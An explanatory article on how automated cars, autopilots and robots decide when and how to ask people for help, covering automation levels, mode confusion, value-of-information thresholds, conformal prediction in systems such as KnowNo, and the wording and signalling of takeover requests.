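# How automated systems ask people for help, and how to detect when the machine's model and the user's model conflict

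## Why automation needs to ask, and what it means for two models to conflict

Automated systems do people's work within limits set by their designers. At those limits, a system often needs a person to supply a fact, make a choice or take the work back. Any signal that asks for this is a request for help. The person has to notice the request, understand it and act in time, and may fail at any of these steps if they have the wrong idea of what the machine is doing. Psychologists and engineers were writing about this problem in process plants and airliners by the early 1980s. People with no special training now face it in cars.

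A car that steers itself along a motorway by the painted lane lines can lose track of them where the paint fades. If the software detects this, it can sound a tone to ask the driver to steer, which helps only if the tone comes early enough and the driver understands it. But the steering may also switch off while the driver, looking at the traffic ahead, believes it is still on. The software has correctly recorded that steering is off, but nothing in the car compares that record with the driver's belief, so the driver finds out when the car begins to drift.

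A car can also get into trouble while its automated steering is on. If the software mistakes a seam in the tarmac for a lane line, it follows the seam without asking the driver for help, because nothing in its data reveals the mistake. An error that the system doesn't detect is called a silent failure.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering association's standard vocabulary for automated driving, includes similar examples. In one, a motorway feature needs clearly visible lane lines. If the lines are faded for a short stretch, it continues by using a digital map or following the car in front. If they stay hidden for longer, it asks the driver to take over. In another, a camera fault stops a steering feature from finding the lane reliably, and the feature shows a message in the centre console and switches itself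 off at the same moment. The driver has to steer at once, but one who doesn't look at the console may think the car is still steering. These are a committee's illustrations, not incident reports. The drop-out with no message is a simplified version of the camera fault.

### Levels, limits and modes

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, 0 to 5, according to which parts of the driving the system does and which the person does. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road and supervises throughout. A Level 2 feature cannot recognise every event that calls for a response, so the driver must handle faded lane markings whether or not a warning comes. *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere* (Bierenkoven, November 2026) describes a current example that drives to whatever address the driver enters and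 allows hands-free driving on highways, but still requires the driver to keep watch.

At Level 3 the system does all of the driving within its limits. The person in the driving seat need not watch the road but must respond to a takeover request, which SAE International calls a "request to intervene". SAE compares this readiness to noticing a telephone ring without having monitored the phone. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. Carmakers are still bringing this level to market. Lambert (2026) reported in *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* that Volkswagen had begun testing in Hefei and was aiming for deliveries in 2027.

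At Level 4, nobody has to respond. If the lane lines disappear permanently, the car brings itself to a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that may be on the hard shoulder or in its lane. Some Level 3 systems can do the same where there is a clear shoulder, but their drivers cannot count on it.

The limits form the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the maker designed the feature for. For the car in the example, that domain is a motorway with visible lines. A mode is a state of the system that determines how it responds to a given input or situation. A driver can safely let go of the wheel when the car is in a mode that steers, but not when it is in one that only holds its speed. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is around them, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A driver who has spent ten minutes reading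 has little of it, even if the takeover request is clear.

A car's automation level reflects the manufacturer's design intent, and SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively establish the level. Under the standard's definitions, a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still supposed to take over. We can therefore infer from a car's level what its driver should be doing, but not what the driver believes.

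### The designer's model, the user's model and the system image

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman supplied terms for that gap in *Cognitive Engineering*, a 1986 book chapter. The design model is the designer's conception of the system, and the user's model is the conception the user forms. The system image lies between the two and consists of everything about the product that the user encounters, including its knobs, displays, error messages and manual.

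Users infer how a product works from what it does and what it displays, so they cannot learn from it anything the designer never made visible. Norman adds that people do not always read documentation, which means most of the explanation has to come from the product itself. Suppose the designer of the motorway feature knows that it depends on painted lane lines, but the dashboard shows the same green steering-wheel symbol whether the lines are fresh or worn. After hours of smooth driving, the driver reasonably concludes that the car steers on motorways.

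A product's label is arguably also part of the system image. The Mercedes system that Bierenkoven tried is labeled "Level 2++". SAE International rejects qualified and fractional levels because they make the levels ambiguous. A buyer could easily read the plus signs as permission to watch a little less.

Norman's design model is an idea in a person's mind. A running system also has its own representation, called the machine's model. In a car, this includes estimates of where the lanes are, a record of which functions are on and perhaps an estimate of whether the driver is paying attention. The machine's model can be wrong even when the design model is sound. Norman mentioned one part of the machine's model in a footnote, the model that an intelligent program might build of its user.

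A model conflict is a difference between the machine's model and the user's model that changes what one of them does or expects. The two models always differ somewhere, and many differences have no such effect. When the car follows its map across a short gap in the paint, for example, the driver may think it is still following the lines, but the mistake is harmless. If the steering drops out and the driver doesn't realise, nobody is steering. This second case is also mode confusion, a conflict about which mode the system is in or what the mode does, and it is simple enough for engineers to analyse formally before a car reaches the road. The machine can also be the one in error. In the example of the seam in the tarmac, the driver can see the road and may have the better model.

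### What automation leaves for people to do

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that better automation can make these problems worse. She wrote mainly about control rooms in process plants, where designers may see operators as unreliable and try to replace them with automation. The designers then leave operators whatever they could not work out how to automate, which can be an arbitrary set of tasks with little support. In practice, operators have to check that the automation is working and take over when it is not.

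Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting with few actions and the output settles quickly, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. After a long period of only watching, a former expert may operate the plant like a novice. Yet operators are usually asked to take over because something has gone wrong, when the work needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would never have had the chance to learn those skills.

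The operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. This is a form of situation awareness, and it takes time to build. Someone who must act quickly after an automatic system hands over control has to decide with very little information.

People also cannot simply watch more closely. Bainbridge cites laboratory vigilance studies from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. An alarm can alert them, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log does not ensure attention either, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems,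 which rarely need a person to step in, may need the largest investment in operator training.

The paper reports no experiment, and the analogy with driving is loose in places. Keeping a car in its lane is a simpler skill than stabilising a chemical process, and drivers still practise it on every road where the feature does not work. They also have far less time to respond than plant operators. For failures that develop within a few seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, however expensive. If none was possible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process. Level 4, where the car must be able to stop itself safely, meets that requirement in principle. Level 3 meets it only in part, because the system keeps driving for some seconds and then relies on a person who was allowed to look away.

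### The autopilot that compensated in silence

Six years later, in *The "Problem" of Automation*, which the Royal Society published in 1990, Norman (1989) blamed designers rather than automation itself. He argued that they had failed to give people continual feedback about what the automation was doing.

Norman's leading case is a China Airlines Boeing 747 that slowly lost power in its outer right engine in 1985. The loss should have swung the nose to the right, but the autopilot compensated by increasing amounts until it reached its limit. By then, in Norman's account, the crew had no time to work out the cause. The aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it, badly damaged. Bainbridge had already described how automatic control can hide a failure by counteracting its effects, so that the trend isn't visible until it is beyond control.

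To show what was missing, Norman asks the reader to imagine that the captain hands the aircraft to the first officer instead of the autopilot. For the captain, the flying is automatic either way. But a first officer who had to push harder and harder on the controls would probably mention it long before knowing why, and the captain would start looking for the cause.

In another of Norman's cases, the pilots at first missed information that was in plain view. A fuel leak on a three-engined airliner was making one wing lighter, and the autopilot kept the aircraft level by turning the control wheel, which all three crew members could see. Neither pilot noticed the wheel until the second officer remarked on an odd fuel reading. While writing the paper, Norman took part in an informal re-run in a NASA simulator, and the second officer there also missed the wheel position, despite having read the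 report of the original incident. One informal trial proves little, but it suggests that merely displaying a fact is a weak form of feedback.

In 1979, a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated, possibly already dead of a heart attack. The first officer made nearly all the required callouts during the approach and got no answer, but the captain answered callouts so rarely that his silence seemed normal. In a simulator study that Norman cites from the accident investigators, captains feigned a subtle incapacitation during the approach, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground. Automation was not to blame for the Cape Cod crash, and Norman concludes that the problem is missing interaction, whether a person or a machine is flying.

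Norman did not think more alarms would help, because single-threshold alarms were already so numerous and unreliable that they caused difficulties of their own. He wanted something closer to the running commentary of a good crew, but he admitted that nobody knew how to build it in general. A programmer could easily write a check for excessive rudder correction, but the next fault would be a different one. He also explained that designers leave feedback out because the automation works without it, so the job looks finished.

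Bainbridge and Norman agree on much of the diagnosis but differ over how far information alone can help. If the China Airlines autopilot had reported its growing corrections, the crew would have had minutes instead of seconds to respond, and they were professionals in current practice. A driver who has let a car steer for years might receive an equally good report and still steer badly. Norman's later writing is somewhat closer to Bainbridge's view. In an essay on automated cars, he criticised the rule in California and other states that a trained driver must sit ready to take over. He argued that automation is most dangerous when it is nearly complete, because the people supervising it learn to expect that it will do its job. Better displays would not obviously change that expectation.

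### Information, a decision or control

What a person needs in order to help depends on what the system asks for. It can ask for information, then decide and act by itself. It can ask for a decision, then carry it out. Or it can ask the person to take control and do the task. SAE International discourages loose use of the word "control", which lawyers and engineers understand differently. When a car asks a person to take control, it is asking them to steer, brake and accelerate.

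In remote assistance, a person outside a driverless car advises it. The standard's examples show that this help can involve both information and decisions. In one, a car stops for an object in its lane that appears too large to drive over. An assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, which is information, and tells the car to proceed, which is a decision. In another, unannounced roadworks block the car and the assistant supplies a new path around them, which is also a decision. The automated system does all the driving in both examples. If the assistant steered the car, SAE International would call it remote driving, which the standard treats separately.

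Requests for help differ in what they require of the person. Identifying a bag takes one look at a camera image. Choosing a path around roadworks takes some understanding of the street and of what the car can do. Taking control at motorway speed takes knowledge of the road ahead and the traffic alongside, as well as practised driving skill, and Bainbridge expected automation to erode both. Requests also differ in how long the machine can wait for an answer. A car that has already stopped can usually wait for someone to identify a bag, much as a language-model agent can wait while its user decides which of two files to delete. A car that has asked its driver to steer can wait only a few seconds before it must do something else.

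Designers can also word one kind of request as though it were another. For example, "Lane lines not visible" reads as information about the road. If the car needs the driver to steer, the driver has to infer that from the message.

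## How a system decides when to ask

Asking for help takes someone's time, and the answer may still be wrong. Going ahead without asking risks an error. To choose between the two, a designer can estimate the expected loss from each in the same unit, such as money or minutes of delay, and compare them.

Let p be the probability that the system's own choice is wrong and L the loss from an error. Acting alone then has an expected loss of pL. Asking costs c, which covers the interruption and the delay, and the person's answer is wrong with probability q. If the system always follows the answer, asking has an expected loss of c + qL. So asking pays when

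pL > c + qL, or equivalently p > c/L + q.

Suppose a delivery robot is unsure which office a parcel belongs to. A wrong delivery is a loss of 1,000, a question is a loss of 5, and the person asked is wrong once in 200 times, so q is 0.005. The robot should ask if p, its chance of choosing the wrong office, is above 5/1,000 + 0.005 = 0.01. If p is 0.03, the expected loss is 30 from acting alone and 10 from asking, so the robot should ask. If p is 0.004, the expected loss from acting alone is 4, so the robot should go ahead without asking.

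| Situation | L | c | q | Ask when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 1,000 | 5 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| Busy helper | 1,000 | 50 | 0.005 | 0.055 |
| Unreliable helper | 1,000 | 5 | 0.100 | 0.105 |
| Minor error | 100 | 5 | 0.005 | 0.055 |

A helper may also not answer. Suppose the helper answers with probability a, and otherwise the robot loses w by waiting and then acts alone. The threshold for asking rises by w(1 − a)/(aL). If w is 5, the threshold rises from 0.01 to 0.015 when the helper answers half the time, and to 0.055 when the helper answers a tenth of the time.

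The rule treats all errors as equally bad and assumes that the system can wait safely, which a car at motorway speed often cannot. It also needs p and q for each case, and a picture that confuses the software may confuse the person too. Finally, it assumes that the system follows the answer. A system could instead weigh the answer against its own evidence, as the simulated robot in *HARPS* (2021) did. When the simulated helper was right only half the time, the robot did not catch significantly more targets than it did with no helper.

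The rule is a simple case of the value of information, a concept from decision theory that *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. *Value of Information* (2026) defines a question's value as the expected utility of acting after the answer minus the expected utility of acting now. In the notation above, this is (p − q)L. The agent subtracts the cost of asking from each question's value, then asks the question with the highest result, or acts without asking if no result is positive. The agent in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) also subtracts the user's cost of answering. It estimates a question's value by sampling something the user might want, simulating how a user who wanted that would reply, and working out how well it could then act.

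On this definition, an answer is worthless if the system would do the same thing whatever the person said.

### Robots that relied on whoever was nearby

*An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction* (Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso, 2010) describes CoBot, an office robot at Carnegie Mellon University that led visitors to their meetings. CoBot had no arms, so it always had to ask for help with doors and coffee. It worked out its position from wifi signals, and when it was unsure, it could ask the visitor to click on its location on a map.

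The researchers tried two triggers for that question: a spread of more than two metres in the estimated position, and a conflict over the next move, as when CoBot would need to turn from some of the likely positions but go straight on from others. They sent CoBot round an 818-metre route with twelve meetings. When either trigger was enough, it asked 62 times, waited 496 seconds for answers and took 2,015 seconds in all. When it needed both, it asked 8 times, waited 64 seconds and finished in 1,653. Without any help it took 1,692 seconds, so requiring both triggers saved only 39 seconds, while asking on either one added more than five minutes.

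Under the stricter rule, CoBot never asked for help in a corridor. Its position along the corridor might be uncertain, but it would continue straight ahead from any of the likely positions, so an answer would not have changed its next move.

Five real visitors then used the robot. Four thought it asked too many questions, though three of them would use it again. The visitor who minded most would use it again only if it asked less. Five people are too few to set a value for c, but their responses suggest that c varies from person to person.

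A visitor walking beside the robot is available to help, but an office worker may be out or in a meeting. Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey (2011), in *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots*, gave each potential helper a separate probability of answering, probability of being right and penalty for being asked. The robot learned both probabilities as it worked. In a simulation with two helpers who answered 70% and 40% of the time, it estimated these rates at 67% and 41% after 5,000 runs. The researchers also assumed that asking the same person again brings no new evidence, unlike taking a second sensor reading. They applied no penalty to unanswered requests, reasoning that these bothered no one. That sets w to zero, so availability no longer affects the threshold. This assumption is generous, because a person can be distracted by a request and still ignore it.

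Rosenthal and Veloso (2012), in *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, surveyed 50 people about a robot that needs someone to press the lift buttons. Most thought it should look for help at the lift before trying an office, because a person already there is pressing the buttons anyway. Respondents said their willingness to help depended on whether they were in a meeting, how recently the robot had last asked and how often it had asked that week. The resulting program waits at the lift for a limited time, then picks the office with the lowest expected burden, counting the robot's journey, the chance that someone is in and willing, the interruption, the walk back and the chance that the helper finds somebody else already at the lift. The survey recorded stated preferences, and people may behave differently when a robot is at the door.

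A person's willingness to help can also change during a task. In *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025), a robot's estimate of the chance that its partner would help fell to 5% after two refusals. When the robot explained that it could not use scissors, the person agreed to the next two requests and the estimate rose to 80%. A robot pesters people if its estimate is too high and attempts things it is bad at if the estimate is too low. Where many machines share a few helpers, as in robotaxi fleets, each question also delays the others in the queue.

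### Where the error probability comes from

The hardest quantity to obtain is p. CoBot calculated a stand-in for it from the spread of its position estimates. Systems built on language models usually start from the probabilities that the model assigns to its own outputs. Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction directly into motor commands. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) obtained a single confidence figure by averaging the probabilities of the commands such a model selected.

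Confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the robot succeeds. For example, the robot should complete 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. Researchers measure the mismatch with the expected calibration error. They sort trials into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and success rate in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of trials.

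Even a small gap between a robot's reported confidence and its actual success rate can make it go ahead when it should ask. Suppose a robot reports 99.5% confidence on tasks that it completes 95% of the time. With the costs in the first example, it should ask when p, the probability of failure, is above 0.01. The robot goes ahead because its reported p is 0.005, but it should have asked because the true p is 0.05, five times the threshold.

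Raw confidence is often miscalibrated because the model is trained to predict the next word or motor command in its examples, not the chance of success. A robot can be sure of its next movement while failing at the task. Zollo and Zemel saw this in simulated tests of models including OpenVLA, a widely used open model. Calibration improved sharply until about halfway through a task, as the robot saw more of the scene, then levelled off or got worse. After a failure that the robot could not undo, the true chance of success was near zero, but the model could still assign a high probability to its next movement.

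Both of their remedies change the robot's reported confidence without changing its movements. In one, they reworded the instruction 20 ways and averaged the confidence across the versions, which cut OpenVLA's calibration error by up to about 40%. In the other, they used past trials to fit a separate correction curve for each dimension of movement, since the gripper may close in nearly every training example while the wrist rotates in only a few.

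### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction allows for the possibility that a system's confidence figures may be wrong, by using past cases to find out how little confidence the correct option sometimes gets. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to robots that plan with a language model, in a system called KnowNo.

One of the paper's examples is the instruction "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are both on the counter. The language model first writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which step is right. The software uses the model's probability for each answer letter as its confidence in that option. This avoids comparing the probabilities of whole sentences, which depend heavily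 on sentence length.

The researchers then collected a calibration set of 400 scenarios of the kind the robot would meet and labelled the correct option in each, which took 1.5 hours for single-step tasks and about 4 hours for longer ones. Each scenario gets a score equal to 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct option, so a high score means the model had little confidence in that option.

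The designer then chooses a target, say 85%, and sorts the 400 scores from lowest to highest. The cut-off, called the quantile, is the 341st score, because 401 × 0.85 rounds up to 341. If the quantile is 0.80, the prediction set in a new situation contains every option with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.80 = 0.20. If the set holds exactly one option, the robot carries it out. If it holds more, the robot shows them to a person and asks the person to choose.

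The table gives invented confidences for two instructions, leaving out the fifth option for simplicity.

| Option | "Place the bowl in the microwave" | "Place the plastic bowl in the microwave" |
|---|---|---|
| Plastic bowl in microwave | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Metal bowl in microwave | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Plastic bowl in sink | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Metal bowl in sink | 0.06 | 0.02 |

For the first instruction, two options reach 0.20, so the robot asks which bowl the person means. For the second, only one option does, so the robot acts. If the designer lowered the target to 75%, the cut-off would move to the 301st score. If that score were 0.65, an option would need a confidence of 0.35, and the robot would put the plastic bowl in the microwave without asking for either instruction.

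The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new case comes from the same source as the 400 old ones, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the 401 positions in the ranking. The correct option is in the set whenever the new score is no higher than the 341st old score, and the chance of that is at least 341/401, or just over 85%. This holds however bad the model's confidence figures are, but poor figures produce larger sets and therefore more questions.

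The 85% is an average over all the calibration sets that Ren and colleagues might have drawn. They therefore used a slightly stricter cut-off, chosen so that the target would hold for 99% of such sets. For tasks with several steps, they scored each sequence by the step at which the correct option got the least confidence.

### What KnowNo achieved on real robots

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, and on a mobile robot in an office kitchen. They compared it with a simpler rule that adds options in order of raw confidence until the total passes a threshold. They set the threshold so that the rule produced correct plans at about the same rate as KnowNo, which let them compare the number of requests for help.

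| Test and method | Target | Correct plan | Task completed | Steps with a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| Sorting, simpler rule | – | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| Sorting, no help | – | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, simpler rule | – | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, no help | – | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met its target for plans in both tests and asked less than the simpler rule. It still asked for help at least once in 92% of the sorting trials, though the researchers had made the instructions ambiguous on purpose. In the kitchen test, the robot completed 76% of tasks against a target of 85%, because it could not always carry out a correct plan. The guarantee covers the choice of plan and assumes that the robot can execute it. It also assumes that the person always answers correctly, which amounts to setting q to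 zero.

The researchers also tested GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on the kitchen scenarios without the robot. The model tended to favour the letters D and E whatever the options were. It still met the target, but it asked for help in 86% of cases.

KnowNo accounts for c and L only through the designer's choice of target. A two-option set leads to a question both when the wrong choice would start a fire and when it would only put a cup in the wrong place. *Value of Information* likewise criticizes earlier methods for ignoring how much is at stake. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) adds that a set that usually contains the right answer may not lead its reader to a good decision.

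### What has changed since 2023

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops the assumption that the robot can execute any plan it chooses. The robot generates ten possible movements, predicts the outcome of each and describes it in words. A vision-language model then picks among the descriptions, with "none of the above" as an extra option. If the prediction set holds one movement, the robot carries it out. If it holds several options, the robot asks what the user meant. If it holds only "none of the above", the robot asks the person to guide the arm. In the previous section's terms, the first request is for a decision and the second is for control.

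When the researchers asked the model directly, it was overconfident, and conformal prediction compensated with sets of options so large that the robot asked too often. For example, the user might tell the robot to put a block in the hole on their "dominant-hand side". If all ten movements led to the right-hand hole, the model chose that hole without considering that the user might be left-handed. The researchers then had the model list what the user might mean, with a probability for each meaning, before judging the options under each one. With this method, the robot asked fewer questions, and the sets still included the correct options often enough to meet the 85% target.

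In a test with a cup, people had to intervene in 6% of the robot's steps with the new method, compared with 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16% when the robot asked for help whenever several trained versions of its controller disagreed. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the researchers counted a clarifying question as a single step of intervention.

Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, set the threshold for asking by counting failures over whole tasks instead of judging single choices. They train a predictor to estimate how far the robot's next movement is from the one an expert would make, and the robot asks for help when the estimate exceeds the threshold. They run the robot through complete calibration tasks at each candidate threshold and count the failures. A threshold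 passes if so few failures would be unlikely from a robot whose true failure rate was at the permitted limit. They then choose the passing threshold that leads to the fewest requests.

With one of the three models tested, average success in simulation rose from 62.8% to 72.0%, with the robot asking for help at 49.0% of decision points. Asking as often but at random gave 65.5%, so most of the gain came from asking at the right moments. A trigger based on the spread of the model's own action probabilities reached 70.2% but asked at 59.1% of decision points. On long tasks, the same robot asked at 66.3% of decision points and still succeeded only 42.7% of the time. The "expert" answering these requests was another trained program, and few people would tolerate so many requests.

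Another recent design comes closer to the cost rule. The robot in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) explores difficult terrain and predicts how well it would do alone and with help. The second prediction accounts for the operator's expertise, so the robot can keep going when it is in trouble but the operator is unlikely to improve the outcome.

### Missed requests, needless requests and silent failures

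Lowering the threshold for asking makes a system less likely to fail to ask when it should, but more likely to ask unnecessary questions. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) measures both kinds of error for a robot arm in a toy kitchen. It labels each step of the arm's attempts by whether the arm needed help, and compares three triggers for asking.

| Trigger | Needed requests missed | Requests that were needless |
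|---|---|---|
| Conformal threshold on the model's uncertainty | 18% | 68% |
| Classifier trained on step-by-step labels | 22% | 20% |
| Classifier trained only on whether each attempt succeeded | 82% | 15% |

The conformal threshold kept missed requests below the researchers' limit of 20%, as designed, but about two thirds of its requests were unnecessary. The threshold used a single number for each step, while the classifiers used the changes in uncertainty over the step's sequence of outputs. The better classifier needed an expert to label every step, and the researchers admit that these labels are partly subjective.

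In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), the user chooses the acceptable miss rate directly. A person watches a few runs and stops the robot when it seems unsafe, and the software then calibrates a warning from those runs. The right miss rate depends on how much harm an error does compared with a needless question. If L is 1,000, c is 5 and the helper is never wrong, one error does as much harm as 200 needless questions, which is a reason to ask freely. But c rises if the system keeps asking. The people Rosenthal and Veloso surveyed were less willing to help a robot that had asked them often or recently.

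A guaranteed success rate is an average across tasks. Suppose 80% of a robot's tasks are easy and it succeeds at 95% of them, but at only 45% of the rest. Its overall success rate is 85%, even though it fails at most of the hard tasks. The guarantee holds only for cases like those in the calibration set. When Karli and colleagues moved objects and added unfamiliar ones, the conformal guarantee no longer applied. Changing the robot can also invalidate the guarantee. Liu and colleagues' robot stored an expert's corrections for later use, so they had to recalibrate it with new tasks after each update.

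None of these methods catches an error that leaves the system's confidence high. If KnowNo's object detector misses the metal bowl, the language model's options don't include it, and the robot doesn't ask for help because only one option is left in the set. The car that follows a seam in the tarmac doesn't ask either, because its estimate of p stays below any threshold.

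## How the request is worded and signalled

Once a system has decided to ask for help, its request has to get the right action from a person. That person may have been reading or working across the room and may know only that a machine made a noise, so the request has to supply the missing context quickly.

### Choosing words for someone who lacks context

*Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics* (Tellex, Knepper and colleagues, 2014) describes a team of small wheeled robots that assembled IKEA tables. Assembling one table took 48 planned steps, and something went wrong about once every two minutes. The software tracked every part with a motion-capture system and checked before and after each step that the parts were where the plan needed them. If a robot should have been holding a table leg and wasn't, the software worked out what a person could do to fix this, such as handing the robot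 the leg, and then had to put that action into words.

The simplest request is "Help me", which leaves the person to work out the problem. A template such as "Please hand me part 2" is more specific, but most people don't know which part is number 2. The researchers' own method generated sentences from a small grammar and scored each one by the probability that a listener would choose the intended action:

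score = fit between the sentence and the intended action ÷ total fit between the sentence and all the actions the listener might choose.

The fit comes from a model that estimates how well words match objects and movements. The researchers trained it mainly on 326 requests that people had written for videos of furniture assembly. Robots normally use such a model to understand commands, but here the software used it to predict how a listener would interpret the software's own sentences, so the method is called inverse semantics.

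Suppose a robot needs the white leg on a black table, and two other white legs are on the floor. The fit figures below are invented.

| Sentence | Fit to the right leg | Fit to each other leg | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Give me the white leg" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9/2.7 = 0.33 |
| "Give me the white leg that is on the black table" | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8/1.0 = 0.80 |

The short sentence fits the correct leg slightly better, because each extra phrase adds a possible mismatch. But it fits the other two legs equally well, so the listener has only a one-in-three chance of picking the correct one. Inverse semantics therefore selects the long sentence, while a method that scored only the fit to the intended action would select the short one.

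The researchers first tested the requests online. People saw a picture of a scene with a request and chose which of five videos matched the robot's request, so a random guess would be right 20% of the time.

| Request | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| "Help me" | 21% |
| Template with part numbers | 47% |
| Best fit to the intended action only | 52.3% |
| Inverse semantics | 64.3% |
| Written by the researchers | 94% |

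The researchers had refined their own sentences by testing them on the same website. Much of the remaining gap came from the generator's small vocabulary. For example, many people confused the leg "near" the black table with the leg "under" it.

Sixteen people then worked on their own assembly task in the same room as the robots. The robots said only "Please help me" to eight of them and used inverse semantics to word their requests to the other eight. People helped without making a mistake 57.1% of the time after the vague request and 77.6% after the specific one. The share of requests that people eventually satisfied rose less, from 70.3% to 80%, and chance could explain that difference. The robots waited up to 60 seconds, so people who had misunderstood could try something else.

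A driver at motorway speed doesn't have a minute to try things, so the rate of mistake-free help matters more in a car. Some participants also answered the robots with questions, which the robots could not handle.

### Giving the reason and the needed action

When a car needs its driver to take over, the first step is always to take hold of the wheel. A picture of two hands on a wheel is enough to request this, but the driver may still not know why they need to take over or what to do once they are steering.

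Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?*, tested requests that supplied more of this. In a driving simulator, 23 people aged 21 to 29 played a number puzzle on a tablet while the car drove itself towards roadworks. Each person did four drives, with a different form of request each time.

| Form of request | 30 seconds before the roadworks | 15 seconds before |
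|---|---|---|
| Beep only | – | Beep |
| Advance notice | Spoken advice to watch the road, because a request will come in 15 seconds | Beep |
| Explanation | – | Beep, then a spoken explanation |
| Both | Spoken notice and explanation | Beep |

One explanation described a red car that had changed lanes three times in ten seconds, added that its driver might be ill or drunk, and told the participant to take over before the roadworks. Participants preferred advance notice and explanations to the plain beep. Their preference doesn't show that they drove better with them, and only two of the 23 had ever used driver assistance.

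Some of the earlier studies that Wiehr and colleagues review did measure behaviour. In one, drivers who heard and saw early on which manoeuvre would be suitable responded faster and kept more time between themselves and the obstacle. In another study, on trust and understanding, people preferred a reason such as "obstacle ahead" to a description such as "the car is braking". A UK government study, *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge*, suggests why such messages might help. People take in simple facts quickly but need longer to anticipate how current events will affect the road ahead, and a good message can tell them some of what to expect.

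However, listening to a spoken explanation uses up the time it is meant to save. The red-car explanation has 35 words in English, which take about 14 seconds to say at an ordinary rate of 150 words a minute. When it followed the beep, a driver who listened to the end before acting would have had about one second left before the roadworks. "Lane lines gone" takes just over a second to say. The researchers had tried to limit the detail, but they could still have cut the remark about illness or drink, because a driver would keep away from an erratic car in either case.

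### One stage or two

Advance notice splits the request into a warning that a takeover is coming and then the request itself. According to Wiehr and colleagues, earlier studies found that an advance sound made people look at the road more before the handover and put down what they were doing sooner. In *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders*, however, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) review two-stage designs and note that a very early warning can seem less urgent or become easy to ignore.

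Using two stages also lets a system act on weaker evidence. The further ahead a car predicts a problem, the more often it will be wrong. If the first stage is only a prompt to look at the road, a false alarm takes a few seconds of the driver's attention instead of making them drive unnecessarily. But the driver has to be able to tell the stages apart. A driver who thinks the first sound means the car has handed over control may grab the wheel, and one who mistakes the second sound for another early warning may keep reading.

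### Sound, light, vibration and scent

The request is usually a sound because sound reaches a driver who is looking elsewhere. A light or message can show more detail and stay visible, but the driver has to look at it. A driver holding a tablet won't feel the steering wheel vibrate, but will still feel vibration in the seat or a brief jab of the brakes.

The best place for a visual request depends on what the driver is doing. *Your Interface, Your Control* (Gomaa, Engel and colleagues, 2025) reports two simulator studies, one with 29 people on the position of the display and one with 37 on requests with 4, 8 or 12 seconds' notice. The request appeared either on the windscreen, in the driver's line of sight, or on a lower display, a tablet 30 centimetres to the right of the wheel. A driver absorbed in a phone may not look at the windscreen, the position earlier research favoured. The researchers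 recommend adapting the request to the situation. They suggest the windscreen and longer notice for a takeover without a hazard in complex surroundings, and the lower display and shorter notice for a hazard in simple surroundings.

The advice to give less notice of a hazard should be treated with caution, because the researchers timed reactions by when the participant pressed a button on the wheel, and a tight deadline can make people press sooner without making them readier to drive. In studies reviewed by Wiehr and colleagues, drivers given shorter notice took over faster but less well.

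More urgent signals don't always make people respond faster either. Gomaa and colleagues cite an experiment by Sadeghian Borojeni and others in which drivers responded quickly to urgent requests on straight roads, but on bends they responded more slowly to urgent requests than to non-urgent ones.

Signals can also indicate a direction, which can be ambiguous in the same way as the table legs. A vibration on the left side of the seat could mean that the hazard is on the left or that the driver should steer left. The two meanings call for opposite actions, so the designer has to find out which one drivers assume without training.

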